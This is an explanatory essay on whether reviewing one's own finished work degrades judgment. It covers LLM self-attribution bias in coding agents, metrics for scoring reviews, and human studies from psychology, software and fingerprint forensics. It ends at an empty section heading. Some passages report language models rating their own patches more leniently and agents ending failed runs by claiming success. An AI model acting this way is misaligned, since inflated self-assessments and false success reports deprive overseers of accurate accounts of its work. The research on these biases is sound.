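# Why reviewing your own finished work can make judgment worse, for people and for AI models

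## What counts as reviewing your own work, and how review is scored

In self-review, the person or system that made a piece of work checks it after finishing it. Writers proofread their own drafts, and programmers read through their changes before a colleague sees them. Language models now check their own output too, often as a routine step in automated work. Researchers in psychology, software engineering and AI have asked how well these checks work and whether they can do harm.

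In a typical case, a user gives a bug report to a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code with little supervision. The agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the user then asks in the same conversation whether the patch is right. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) recreate this exchange in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They ask the model to rate the patch from 1 to 10, where 1 or 2 means that it is fundamentally wrong and 9 or 10 means that it should pass every test. For comparison, they show the model a patch in a new conversation, as a proposal from an unnamed source. The software project's own tests determine whether the patch works.

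Some working systems include self-review as a step. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), an agent that has submitted a patch receives up to three further prompts to act as "a hostile, meticulous reviewer of your own work". It has to work out the correct result from the bug report before it looks again at what its patch produces.

An artifact is the finished thing under review, whether a patch, a text, an answer or an action. The meaning of "self-review" is less settled. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) uses the word for a tool at the company GA technologies because the developer who wrote the change requests the review and reads the result. But the reviewing is done by model instances that start without the earlier conversation, which makes them closer to outsiders than to authors.

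### Two claims about authors as reviewers

Warnings against self-review often fail to distinguish between two claims. The first is that authors review their own work worse than outsiders do. A researcher can test this by giving the same work to its author and to someone else, then comparing what they find. The second is that reviewing makes the author's judgment worse, so that the author becomes surer of a wrong answer or abandons a right one. Testing this requires measuring the author's judgment before and after the review, but it doesn't require an outsider.

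Self-review may catch fewer errors than outside review, and it may make the author's judgment worse, but either can be true without the other. An author who finds two errors where an outsider would find four has still found two, so a team might reasonably keep self-review as a first pass. If reviewing also damages the author's judgment, leaving that pass out may be better.

Evidence for one claim can look like evidence for the other. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes something resembling a before-and-after test, in which a model reviewed its work twice in one conversation and scored lower the second time. Some of the drop may come from errors the model had already reported and did not repeat, because the second request told it to concentrate on parts it had not pointed out before.

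### Context, turns and sessions

A language model works by continuing the text it is given, which is called its context. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as independent, with no memory carried over from the last one. A chat seems continuous because the software sends the earlier messages along with the new one. Each message carries a label, such as "user turn" for what the person wrote or "assistant turn" for what the model wrote. A coding agent's context also includes every file the agent has read and the output of every command, according to Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code.

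A session is one such run of turns. In same-session review, the model that made the artifact reviews it with the conversation that produced it still in context. In fresh-context review, the reviewer, which may be the same model, works in a new session without that conversation.

In AI products, it can be unclear how much of the drafting process a reviewer has access to. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and in OpenAI's system a setting determines whether reasoning from earlier turns is available later. Claude Code condenses long conversations into summaries as they near the size limit, so an agent that reviews its patch at the end of a long job may have only an outline of how it wrote the patch. A reviewer that looks fresh may also have more context than it should. Claude Code can pass a review to a subagent, a separate instance of the model that the main one starts. The *Claude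 Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that this instance may be a fork, which has access to the drafting conversation, and advises users to check its opening output for signs of that access.

The conversation history is text that the developer sends, so the developer can also make it up. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* notes that earlier assistant turns don't have to come from the model. An experimenter can therefore plant an error in an assistant turn, where the model's own words would normally be.

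Because of this possibility, research on models often distinguishes between on-policy tests, in which a model judges what it generated itself, and off-policy tests, in which it judges material from another source. Researchers choose separately which turn the material appears in. They can put a patch the model wrote in a user turn without naming an author, or put one it never wrote in an assistant turn.

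Off-policy tests are convenient because every model faces identical errors, but a model may treat text planted under its label differently from its real output. Models show self-attribution bias when they rate an action more leniently because the conversation presents it as their own. Khullar and colleagues found this bias to be strongest on-policy, when the model had actually produced the action.

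### Four differences between an author and an outsider

People and models may rate something highly just because they made or chose it. This effect is hard to isolate, because their own work also has a familiar style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style as a factor by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 ready-written sentences, and repeat this 30 times. Each model then judged pairs of selections, one its own and one another model's, that it had scored almost equally without labels. This time the selections were labeled, half of them falsely. Labeling a selection as the judge's "own selection" raised its score by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, compared with labeling it as another model's, and the true source made no significant difference. Because the pairs started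 with nearly equal scores, this part of the study tests the effect of the label and is a poor test of whether real authorship matters.

The author has also seen the earlier answer and the reasoning behind it, including the moment when the work seemed finished. A person can only wait for the memory of this to fade, while a model loses it completely in a new session. Anthropic recommends fresh-context review because the reviewer then sees the change and the criteria but "not the reasoning that produced the change". An outsider who reads the author's account can pick up part of the author's view. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of whether an agent operating a computer had completed its task. The judges relied far more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots, and often accepted failed runs that ended with the agent claiming success.

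The author usually has the advantage of knowing the requirements. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* that coding agents can return plausible patches that leave out required behavior. A reviewer who has never seen the request may have no way to notice the omission. But Song suggests that a reviewer who has the request may check the artifact against it line by line and miss faults that the request does not mention.

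Finally, an author brings the same knowledge and the same blind spots to the review as to the work. A programmer who misunderstood a date format while writing will probably misunderstand it while checking. A model's blind spots come from its training, so starting a new session doesn't remove them. A different model may have different blind spots, but Sun and colleagues found that their judges tended to fail on the same hard cases, and a majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point.

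Most studies vary more than one of these four at once, though Song is more explicit about this than most. Song's experiment used 30 artifacts and several kinds of reviewer, which differed as follows.

| Reviewer | Sees the conversation behind the artifact | Sees the original request | Same model as the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | yes | yes | yes |
| New session, artifact only | no | no | yes |
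| New session, artifact and request | no | yes | yes |
| Another model, artifact only | no | no | no |
| Another model, artifact and request | no | yes | no |

A new session that sees only the artifact lacks both the earlier conversation and the original request, so either could explain a difference between its review and the same session's. Including the request in both sessions would separate the two, but in Song's experiment the task wording also differed, because the new session was told that the artifact was an AI's output. Using a different model changes the reviewer's ability as well as its blind spots.

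Studies of people have the same problem. A colleague who reviews a patch did not write it, did not see the drafts, may not know what was requested and has learned different things. If the colleague finds more bugs, that supports using outside reviewers. But it doesn't show whether a clean session, a better statement of the requirements or a reviewer with different knowledge would have been enough on its own, which is most of what someone designing a review step needs to know.

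### Recall, precision and F1

A review can be scored by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of all real errors that the reviewer found. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are real errors. If a piece of work has five errors and the reviewer reports four findings, two of which are real errors, recall is 2/5, or 40%, and precision is 2/4, or 50%.

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

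F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 is close to the lower one, according to Google's machine-learning course. A reviewer who catches all five errors by listing 100 findings has a recall of 100%, a precision of 5% and an F1 of under 10%.

Calculating these figures requires knowing the real errors. Researchers often plant them, as Song did with five in each artifact. If a reviewer then reports a real defect that nobody planted, it counts as a false positive. If one of the two false findings in the example were such a defect, the true precision would be 75%. Song used a program to match findings to errors, and a finding with the right line number could earn credit even if it misdescribed the fault.

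A smaller problem is that averaging can make F1 look inconsistent with precision and recall. If one review of the five-error artifact reports a single real error and another reports 25 findings that include all five, each has an F1 of 33%. But their average precision and average recall are both 60%, which would give an F1 of 60%. Song calculates F1 for each review and then averages the scores, so the published F1 can't be calculated from the precision and recall printed beside it.

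### Verdicts, ratings and two ways to fail

Many reviews end in a verdict, accept or reject. Rejecting correct work is a false rejection, and the rate of false rejections matters as much as the share of bad work caught. Overall accuracy doesn't show either rate. On a set of hard cases that Sun and colleagues assembled, about 70% of the runs had failed. The best judge was right 69.7% of the time, and a judge that rejected everything would have done equally well. Sun and colleagues therefore also report the share of successful runs accepted and the share of failed runs caught. A judge that always rejects averages 50% across those two shares.

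The usual measure for ratings is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's *Classification* explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. If good patches are the positive examples, 1.0 means that every good patch outranks every bad one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ties count as half, which matters when a model rates patches in whole numbers from 1 to 10. If two good patches get 9 and 6 and two bad ones get 6 and 3, the good patch ranks higher in three of the four possible good-bad pairs and ties in the other, so AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

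AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, and this separates two failures that are easy to confuse. Three invented reviewers rate the same four patches, and a patch needs at least a 5 for approval:

| Reviewer | Good patches | Bad patches | Average rating | AUROC | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8, 7 | 4, 3 | 5.5 | 1.0 | both good ones |
| Lenient | 10, 9 | 6, 5 | 7.5 | 1.0 | all four |
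| Undiscriminating | 8, 3 | 7, 4 | 5.5 | 0.5 | one good, one bad |

The lenient reviewer ranks the patches correctly but scores them all two points too high. Raising the bar to 7 corrects for this, provided someone has noticed the inflation. The undiscriminating reviewer's average rating looks sensible, but no bar can correct for an inability to tell good patches from bad. A study that reports only higher average ratings for a model's own work has shown leniency. Whether the model has also become worse at telling good work from bad needs a separate measurement.

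Real judges can fail in both ways, and a poor one can distort a study's result. In the part of their experiment without labels, Chae and colleagues found that models seemed to favor their own selections by 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. Two of the ten judges had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, so their ratings did little to distinguish the selections. Without those two judges, the advantage fell to 0.003 points.

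Scoring also needs to account for how strict a reviewer is. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. Guo and colleagues saw this effect when they gave reviewers structured but unchecked evidence about 154 patch attempts. The reviewers caught more defective patches but also rejected more correct ones, so they may have become stricter without getting better at telling the two apart. In a later test on 122 new attempts, with an evidence format chosen beforehand for each reviewer, five of six reviewers caught more defective patches and rejected fewer correct ones, which greater strictness alone cannot explain.

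## Laboratory experiments with people judging their own choices, arguments and writing

In a laboratory, researchers can mislead people about what they chose or wrote. A participant may believe that they picked an option they had rejected, or that their own argument was a stranger's. This changes the belief about authorship while the material stays the same, which hardly ever happens in a workplace. Psychologists have used this deception mainly with choices and arguments. For writing, they have relied on simpler comparisons between authors and other readers.

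### Memory for chosen and rejected options

People tend to rate and remember an option more favorably once they have chosen it, a tendency called choice-supportive bias. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) tested for this bias in memory. They asked students to choose between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates, each described by a list of good and bad features. One roommate, for instance, was good at resolving conflicts but often drank until passing out. After 5 to 45 minutes of other tasks, the students saw the features again, mixed with some new ones, and had to say which option each feature had belonged to or that it was new.

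Mather and colleagues then calculated how far each student's answers favored one option, A, over the other, B:

lean toward A = (share of good features attributed to A + share of bad features attributed to B) − (share of bad features attributed to A + share of good features attributed to B)

A student who assigns 60% of the good features and 40% of the bad ones to A, and the rest to B, gets (0.6 + 0.6) − (0.4 + 0.4), or 0.4. The researchers converted these scores to standard deviations from the average for that pair of options, and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. This keeps an option that everybody remembers fondly from counting as evidence of a link between choice and memory. Without such a link, the final average would be zero. It was 0.22 for both the job candidates (142 students) and the blind dates (75 students), and 0.35 and 0.44 in two groups that chose between the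 roommates (77 and 172 students). Another 207 students had to reject a roommate instead of choosing one, and their memories favored the remaining roommate by 0.28.

The students' memories were fairly good. When they recognized a feature, they attributed it to the right option between 74% and 95% of the time, depending on the scenario and on whether the feature was good or bad. The bias was stronger for good features than for bad ones. In some scenarios it extended to new features that had belonged to neither option, which closer attention to the preferred option while choosing can't explain.

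However, a student who chose the English roommate presumably liked that description better to begin with. That preference could have produced both the choice and the flattering memory, and the act of choosing might have contributed nothing. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, avoided this problem by studying people who misremembered what they had chosen. They had 80 students make five choices and return two days later. Fifty misremembered at least one choice. For those choices, their memories favored the option they thought they had picked, by 0.56 on the same kind of score, compared with 0.28 for the choices they remembered correctly. The difference was not statistically significant.

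The memory could still have produced the belief, since someone who clearly recalls a roommate's bad habits might conclude that they must have turned that roommate down. So in another experiment Henkel and Mather planted the belief. Students came back after a week and received forms on which the experimenter had circled their earlier choices. For two of the four pairs in the analysis, the circled option was the one the student had rejected. Of the 61 students, 48 gave reasons for the choices they had never made and expressed no doubts about them. Their memories favored the circled option by 0.47 when the reminder was true and by 0.50 when it was false. They also rated memories that favored the circled option as more vivid, even when the remembered feature had not been in either description. An earlier preference can't explain the results for the false reminders, because the students had originally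 chosen the other option.

People's memory may favor an option even when they don't believe they chose it. Benney and Henkel (2006) assigned options to some of their participants. These participants' memory favored the assigned option when they thought someone had picked it in their best interest, using their personality profile, but not when they thought it was assigned at random. People seem to assume that a carefully picked option was probably the better one, and to fill gaps in their memory to match. If so, an editor who trusts the writer could share some of the writer's bias.

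These are all memories of options that are no longer in view. Authors reviewing their own work can normally see the finished work but not the alternatives they discarded, so this kind of bias is most likely to matter when they recall those alternatives.

### Ratings before and after a choice

Older research deals with liking instead of memory. In the free-choice experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected one's goes down. For some fifty years, most psychologists took this as proof that choosing changes preferences. Then Chen and Risen pointed out that the ratings could shift this way even if the choice only revealed an existing preference. For example, someone might rate both Greece and Thailand 4 out of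 6 as vacation destinations but like Greece slightly more. They will probably choose Greece, and their next rating, made with more practice on the scale, will probably put Greece ahead.

*Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, 2010) describes an experiment in which people's preferences could not affect their choices. The 21 participants first rated how happy they would be at each of 80 vacation destinations. The researchers then told them that two of the names would flash on the screen too briefly to read, and asked them to choose the left or the right one. In fact, only nonsense characters flashed. After the participant pressed a button, a destination appeared on each side, with a star over the "chosen" one. In about three-quarters of the trials, the participant had rated the two destinations equally. Ratings of the chosen destinations rose afterwards, while ratings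 of the rejected ones stayed the same. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice and the participants only pressed the matching button. Their ratings did not change.

In Henkel and Mather's experiment, people's beliefs about what they had chosen were set against their original preferences, whereas here people had no relevant preference and the belief still had an effect. Sharot and colleagues offer two explanations. Committing to one of two equal options may be uncomfortable, and people may reduce the discomfort by deciding that the options weren't equal. Or people may learn what they like partly by observing what they choose, and so treat a random button press as information about themselves.

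Groups of about 20 are small, and later results are mixed. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* (2017) describes a blind-choice test in which 44 people's ratings of landscape pictures did not change. But Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs that avoid the flaw in Brehm's method. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that selective publication explained it.

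A large experiment with real money, by contrast, found almost no effect of earlier choices on later ones. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) had people choose between gambles, one of which was later played out for payment. Each person first chose between a target gamble and one that was plainly worse or plainly better, assigned at random, so accepting or rejecting the target did not reflect their own taste. Later they chose between the target and a third gamble that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Over eight such decisions, the 298 people who had accepted the targets chose them 6.05 times on average, and the 288 who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had designed the experiment to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, half the average in the meta-analysis.

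The gambles had stated odds and prizes, while people given only the name of a vacation destination have to imagine much of what it is like. People also have very little to justify to themselves when they take the obviously better gamble. Either difference could explain why the effect did not appear. If vagueness is the important difference, writers should be more biased about the tone of an essay than about whether its figures add up.

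### Putting more into a failing decision

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for starting it. The classic demonstration is Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which business students played a company executive. Some awarded research money to one of two divisions, learned that its results had since improved or declined, and then divided a second sum between the divisions. Others made only the second decision, after reading that an earlier executive had made the first. Students who had picked a declining division themselves gave it more than students who had inherited it.

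It is harder to say whether the extra money was a mistake, because the exercise had no correct answer and a struggling division may need research more than a thriving one. But the comparison does show that responsibility for an earlier decision can affect the next one. An author might likewise keep repairing a failed draft that an outsider would throw away.

### Reviewing one's own argument as a stranger's

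In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) got people to judge their own arguments without knowing it. They recruited 237 people online and gave them five short logic problems. For each problem, participants picked one of five answers and typed an explanation. They then went through the problems again, this time seeing their earlier answer next to an answer and explanation attributed to another participant, and could change their answer.

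For four of the problems, the reminder was true and the researchers had written the other explanation themselves. The remaining problem, shown fourth, contained a swap. Suppose A was the valid answer and a participant had chosen C. A now appeared as the participant's own earlier answer, and C appeared as the other person's, with the explanation the participant had typed for it a few minutes before. Participants who had correctly chosen A saw a common wrong answer credited to them and their own sound argument credited to someone else. Anyone who stayed with the answer shown as theirs was rejecting their own argument. At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked who had noticed.

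In this experiment, 53% said that they had. Of the 108 people in the analysis who had not, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and only 41% of those for right ones, so they were telling the two apart to some extent, though loyalty to whatever answer appeared under their name may also have contributed to the rejections.

A further experiment, with 174 people, added a step closer to ordinary self-review. Participants first gave quick, intuitive answers. They then wrote an explanation for each answer, with the chance to change it, before the swap took place. The table gives the results on the swapped problem for people who didn't notice the swap.

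| Stage | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining their own quick answer (second experiment) | 24% | 20% |
| Judging their own argument as a stranger's (second experiment) | 43% | 69% |
| Judging their own argument as a stranger's (first experiment) | 41% | 66% |

While explaining their answers, these people gave up right and wrong ones at about the same rate. When they mistook their own arguments for a stranger's, they gave up both more often, but the increase was much larger for wrong answers. The average of the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers given up was 48% in the explaining stage and 63% with the disguised arguments. Always keeping or always rejecting an answer would score 50%.

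In the explaining stage, participants as a whole averaged 2.9 right answers out of five both before and after writing their explanations, so going back over their own answers neither improved nor worsened them overall.

The swap kept the argument's wording but changed both its apparent author and the answer credited to participants, so the argument now contradicted what they took to be their own view. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement matters because people check an argument lightly when they agree with its conclusion, even if the argument is someone else's. If so, a colleague who already believes that a patch works might check it as laxly as the programmer who wrote it. To separate the effects of authorship and agreement, researchers would have to present participants' own arguments as a stranger's without changing the answers credited to them, and many more participants would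 probably notice the trick.

The swap also gave a hint to participants who had answered wrongly. They now saw the right answer credited to them, and some may have recognized it as right without examining their old argument.

Another difficulty is that the people who noticed the swap had reasoned better. In the first experiment, 64% of those with the right answer said they had noticed, compared with 41% of those with a wrong one. An article in Discover suggests that some of the people who didn't notice weren't paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. The number who noticed may be inflated, since only 32% of them could say which problem had been altered. Still, the main result comes from people who failed to recognize something they had typed minutes earlier, which few writers of a long report would do.

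### Proofreading one's own text

Daneman and Stainton (1993) used a more natural task in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*. Participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life and began proofreading 20 minutes later. The researchers compared how well participants found errors in their own essay, in another person's essay that they had just read in an error-free version, and in another person's essay that was new to them. A typical error was "student like" for "student life", which a simple spelling checker would miss.

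People found the most errors in other people's essays that they had read beforehand, fewer in unfamiliar essays, and the fewest in their own. Knowing a text therefore helped them find errors only when the knowledge came from reading it rather than writing it.

Other experiments on familiarity have also produced conflicting results. Researchers usually make a passage familiar by having people read, copy or memorize it before they proofread it. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* (Harris and Perfetti, 2016) describes work in which an earlier reading made proofreading faster and more accurate, and other work in which people became less likely to notice errors as the text became more familiar. The conflict may be partly due to the materials. People saw the whole essay both times in the work where familiarity helped, but in the work where it hurt, they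 studied whole essays and then proofread single sentences taken from them.

How people become familiar with a text also seems to matter. Harris and Perfetti cite research in which typing out a passage made people better at noticing misspellings in it later, while composing an essay from the same information did not. A likely reason is that people copying a text have to attend to its letters, while people composing one start with a meaning and look for words to express it. When they reread their own writing, they already know what each sentence is supposed to say, so they may see the word they intended instead of the one they wrote.

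Harris and Perfetti's experiments fit this explanation. They planted 40 misspellings in a 14-page biography of Al Gore and varied how easily readers could guess the misspelled words. "Sistem", for example, came after "solar" in one version and "cosmos" in another. In all three experiments, readers caught errors more reliably in words that were hard to predict. The first experiment's analysis included 71 students. None of the readers had written the biography, so this is indirect evidence about authors, but it is relevant to them because they can predict almost every word of their own text.

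In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people searched for a particular letter in an essay they had written and in one by another participant. They missed the letter less often in their own essay, which is evidence against the idea that writers simply look less closely at their own work. A letter search has a definite target and doesn't require noticing that anything is wrong. Writers may therefore do better if they look for one specific kind of fault at a time, although nobody in this experiment was looking for errors.

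### Whether waiting helps

Daneman and Stainton repeated their experiment with two weeks, instead of 20 minutes, between writing and proofreading. From the results they concluded that the author's disadvantage probably comes from extreme familiarity with the text, not from anything special about having produced it. If so, putting a draft aside should help as the memory of it fades, but the two intervals are too far apart to show whether one night would be enough.

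Waiting may do less to correct an author's view of past choices. Henkel and Mather found choice-supportive memories after two days, and again after a week, when a circle on a form was enough to influence what people remembered. Mather and colleagues expect the bias to be most common when people remember little about which option a feature belonged to, because they then have to rely on knowing what they chose. An author who returns to a draft after two weeks might notice typing errors they had missed, but still remember the rejected outline as worse than it was.

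Waiting before rereading can help authors catch slips such as "student like", which they recognize as soon as they see them, but it doesn't remove their blind spots.

### From short tasks to professional work

The evidence that authorship itself matters is strongest for choices, because the false reminders and blind choices changed little except what people believed about their own role. For arguments, apparent authorship changed together with agreement, so their effects are hard to separate. For writing, Daneman and Stainton conclude that authorship matters mainly because it makes people so familiar with the text.

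Professional work differs from all of these tasks in ways that could weaken or strengthen the bias. Most of the choices were hypothetical. Mather and colleagues suggest that people may remember important real decisions in more detail, which would make misattribution less likely, but that emotion and the wish to have been right could make it more likely. Professionals may also have to answer for errors they miss, while students faced no consequences for misremembering an imaginary roommate.

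The participants also knew little about their work that someone else couldn't quickly learn. All the information about the two roommates fit on one page, and another student could read an essay on student life in minutes and know nearly as much about it as the writer did. A programmer who has spent three weeks on a change knows why it avoids the obvious solution and which parts caused trouble. That knowledge could easily outweigh a modest bias in favor of the work, but the programmer also has far more to defend than someone who wrote for half an hour.

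## Field studies of people checking work in software, radiology and fingerprint examination

Professionals who check work usually know who did it and often know what that person concluded, and an error may come to light years later or never. Field studies therefore can't separate the effects of authorship and knowledge as clearly as the laboratory experiments with false reminders and blind choices did. But their participants are trained professionals whose mistakes matter, and the largest study covers more than a million women.

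This research varies in who does the checking and what the checker can see of earlier judgments. An organization can change either one alone. For example, a crime laboratory can send a fingerprint to a new examiner and still tell that examiner the earlier conclusion.

### Programmers checking their own code

The advice that programmers shouldn't test their own code goes back at least to Gerald Weinberg's *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971). Weinberg drew on cognitive dissonance theory, the idea that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and change one of them to relieve the discomfort. In the central passage, which the computer scientist Alex Groce quotes in a review of the book, Weinberg argued that programmers who see a program as an extension of their own ego will set out to prove it correct and overlook errors that are "monstrous to another eye".

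Weinberg's remedy was "egoless programming", in which colleagues regularly exchange their work and expect to find errors in all of it. On Weinberg's page for the book's *Silver Anniversary Edition*, Johanna Rothman describes the goal as having everyone find defects, "including the author".

Two other works helped make checking by colleagues standard practice. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described the formal inspection, in which a small team with assigned roles goes through a design or program under a trained moderator. In *The Art of Software Testing* (1979), Glenford Myers made it a principle that programmers should avoid testing their own programs.

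These works rest on argument, experience and the results of team inspections, not on a randomized comparison of authors and colleagues. Groce, who agrees with Weinberg about the danger, describes the book as provisional and its anecdotes and rough experiments as illustrations. A team inspection that finds many defects shows that the procedure works, but the author is often on the team, and the inspection doesn't show what the author would have found alone with the same hours and checklist.

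A fair test would have each programmer write a piece of code and then use a coin toss to decide whether they review that code or a colleague's. Even then, the result would depend on when counting starts. Suppose a programmer makes ten errors, corrects six while writing and submits the code with four. A colleague then finds two of the four, and the programmer, looking again, finds none. The colleague has found 50% of the errors present at submission and the programmer 0%, but the programmer had already found 60% of the original ten. The errors that remain at submission are the ones the programmer has already missed, so almost any competent outsider has an advantage in finding them.

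The records of Watts Humphrey's Personal Software Process, a training method from the 1990s, capture some of that earlier work. Engineers who follow it log when they introduced and removed each defect. They also review their own code before they compile it (translate it so the computer can run it), using a checklist based on the mistakes they usually make. Humphrey measured each review by its yield, the share of the defects present that it removes. If an engineer finds seven defects in a review and three more while compiling and testing, the review's yield is 70%.

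Engineers trained this way remove a substantial share of their own defects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that authors can't see their errors at all. The yields overstate the true share, though, because the total leaves out defects that nobody discovers. A review before compiling also catches many slips, such as a misspelled name, that the compiler would have caught a minute later. An engineer with a 70% yield could therefore catch a much smaller share of misunderstandings of what the program should do. No colleague reviewed the same code at the same stage for comparison.

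A study at Cisco Systems also suggests that authors can usefully check their own work, though it comes from SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. Reviewers found fewer defects in changes that authors had gone through beforehand and annotated with explanations. One explanation is that authors notice mistakes when they have to explain each step, and correct them before the review. But notes can also persuade reviewers that the code is fine, or direct them to the parts the author has already thought about. Authors also weren't randomly assigned to prepare their changes, so careful programmers may be the ones who both add notes and make fewer errors. Counting defects found after the review would help separate the first two explanations, because defects that reviewers had missed would turn up later.

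There is evidence that presentation alone affects what reviewers find. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes an experiment in which 106 developers reviewed a change that had defects in its first and last files. They spent less time on the last file and were less likely to find the defect there. Rahman and colleagues themselves surveyed 1,355 developers, 64% of whom worried that the usual alphabetical order of files might cause them to miss bugs, although a survey can't show how many they actually missed. If the order of files can change a review, an author's notes could plausibly do so too.

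### Newcomers in the control room

In 1984, David Woods studied how nuclear power plant operators handled simulated emergencies. Crews often caught their own slips, such as pressing the wrong switch, but when they misjudged the state of the plant, they tended to hold on to that diagnosis until someone new came in and questioned it.

*Behind Human Error* (1994), a book by Woods and colleagues, reports the same pattern from a later synthesis of several studies of real and simulated emergencies. Mistaken assessments were discovered mainly through other crew members "who brought a fresh point of view into the situation". These colleagues had similar training, so the pattern doesn't depend on the reviewer being more expert.

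The book also explains why a wrong diagnosis is hard for a crew to catch. That one mistake leads operators to skip actions the real situation requires and take others that would be right if the diagnosis were correct. If they then check each action against the diagnosis, everything appears to be in order. Operators are more likely to notice a slip, such as opening the wrong valve, because it conflicts with what they meant to do. A programmer who has misunderstood a requirement is in the same position as the crew, since the code may do exactly what the programmer intended.

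Newcomers didn't make the original diagnosis, but they also arrive later than the crew, when there is more evidence. The crew may have seen a small leak grow, with each reading only slightly worse than the last, while a colleague who walks in after twenty minutes sees a plant that is plainly in trouble. Automatic systems can make this worse by compensating for a fault until they reach their limit, so that the early symptoms look minor and the collapse comes as a surprise. Nobody assigned the newcomers at random, so we can't tell from their success how much of the advantage comes from lacking the crew's commitment to the diagnosis and how much from timing.

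*Behind Human Error* says that people can correct errors only if they have time and if the display lets them see that the system is not in the state they expected. A crew may therefore fail to correct an error because its instruments hide the mismatch. Accident records also make people look worse at correcting themselves than they are. As the engineer Jens Rasmussen pointed out, incident reports count the errors that nobody corrected in time, while corrected errors usually leave no trace. Researchers can observe both kinds of error in a simulator.

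Reviewers who had no part in the work can also be biased by what they know when they start. People judge a decision more harshly when they know it turned out badly, even after being warned about this tendency, which psychologists call outcome bias. Knowing the result also leads people to exaggerate what anyone could have foreseen, which is called hindsight bias. For example, an investigator who already knows that a reactor overheated will find the warning signs obvious.

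### The Mayfield fingerprint

The most closely studied failure of a second check is the FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. After the Madrid train bombings of March 11, 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI images of fingerprints, including one from a plastic bag. An FBI examiner named Green marked seven features in that print and ran a computer search of prints from more than 47 million people. Mayfield's print was among the candidates, and Green concluded that it matched. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract, verified the match, and the head of the unit, Wieners, reviewed it and agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6 and held him for two weeks (Ryan 2006, *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*). It released him after the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Daoud.

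The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General knew that Daoud's finger had left the print, which investigators of such errors seldom know, so it could tell which features in Green's comparison were real (*Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, 2006). Green had charted 15 points of agreement with Mayfield's print. Ten corresponded to real features of Daoud's finger. At the other five, Daoud's finger had no such feature, and the print from the bag was blurred or ambiguous. None of those five was among the seven features Green had marked before seeing Mayfield's print.

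The investigators concluded that Green had reasoned backward, finding features in the blurred print because they were visible in Mayfield's. This is anchoring, in which an answer someone has already seen influences their later judgment. It happened before anyone was asked for a second opinion, and it affected both what Green took the evidence to be and the conclusion. A later examiner who received only the chart of 15 points could not have told the five doubtful ones from the rest.

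Massey, the verifier, knew that Green had declared a match. A panel of seven outside experts convened by the FBI described the later examinations as "tainted" by this knowledge. The Office of the Inspector General was less sure. Massey declined an interview and had left no record of how he reached his conclusion. But he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on copies, which doesn't suggest carelessness, and his work assignments did not depend on Green. Wieners admitted that knowing the earlier conclusions and respecting the people who had reached them had biased his review, but he had not carried out a full examination, and the rules did not require one.

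The investigators gave particular weight to a fourth examiner, Kenneth Moses, whom the court had appointed to give an independent opinion. Moses had no reason to protect anyone at the FBI and still agreed with the match, which is good evidence that fear of contradicting a colleague doesn't fully explain the error. His agreement is much weaker evidence that knowing the earlier conclusion did no harm, because he knew it too. In a later presentation, Moses recalled the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

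A blind second reading, by an expert who hadn't seen the first expert's conclusion, might also have failed, because the two men's fingerprints were unusually alike. The ten features lay in similar positions on both, and the investigators knew of no earlier case in which prints from different people had shared more than eight or nine in sequence. The computer search made such a coincidence more likely because it picks out the closest prints among hundreds of millions. One panel member had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one had started with a computer search.

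Wieners had headed the unit since 2001, and in that time its examiners had made thousands of identifications, but no disagreement between an examiner and a verifier had reached him. The examiners may have been so careful that there was nothing to dispute, or the verifiers may have stopped being much of a check, and the two can't be told apart by counting agreements.

### Reexamining and explaining one's own mistake

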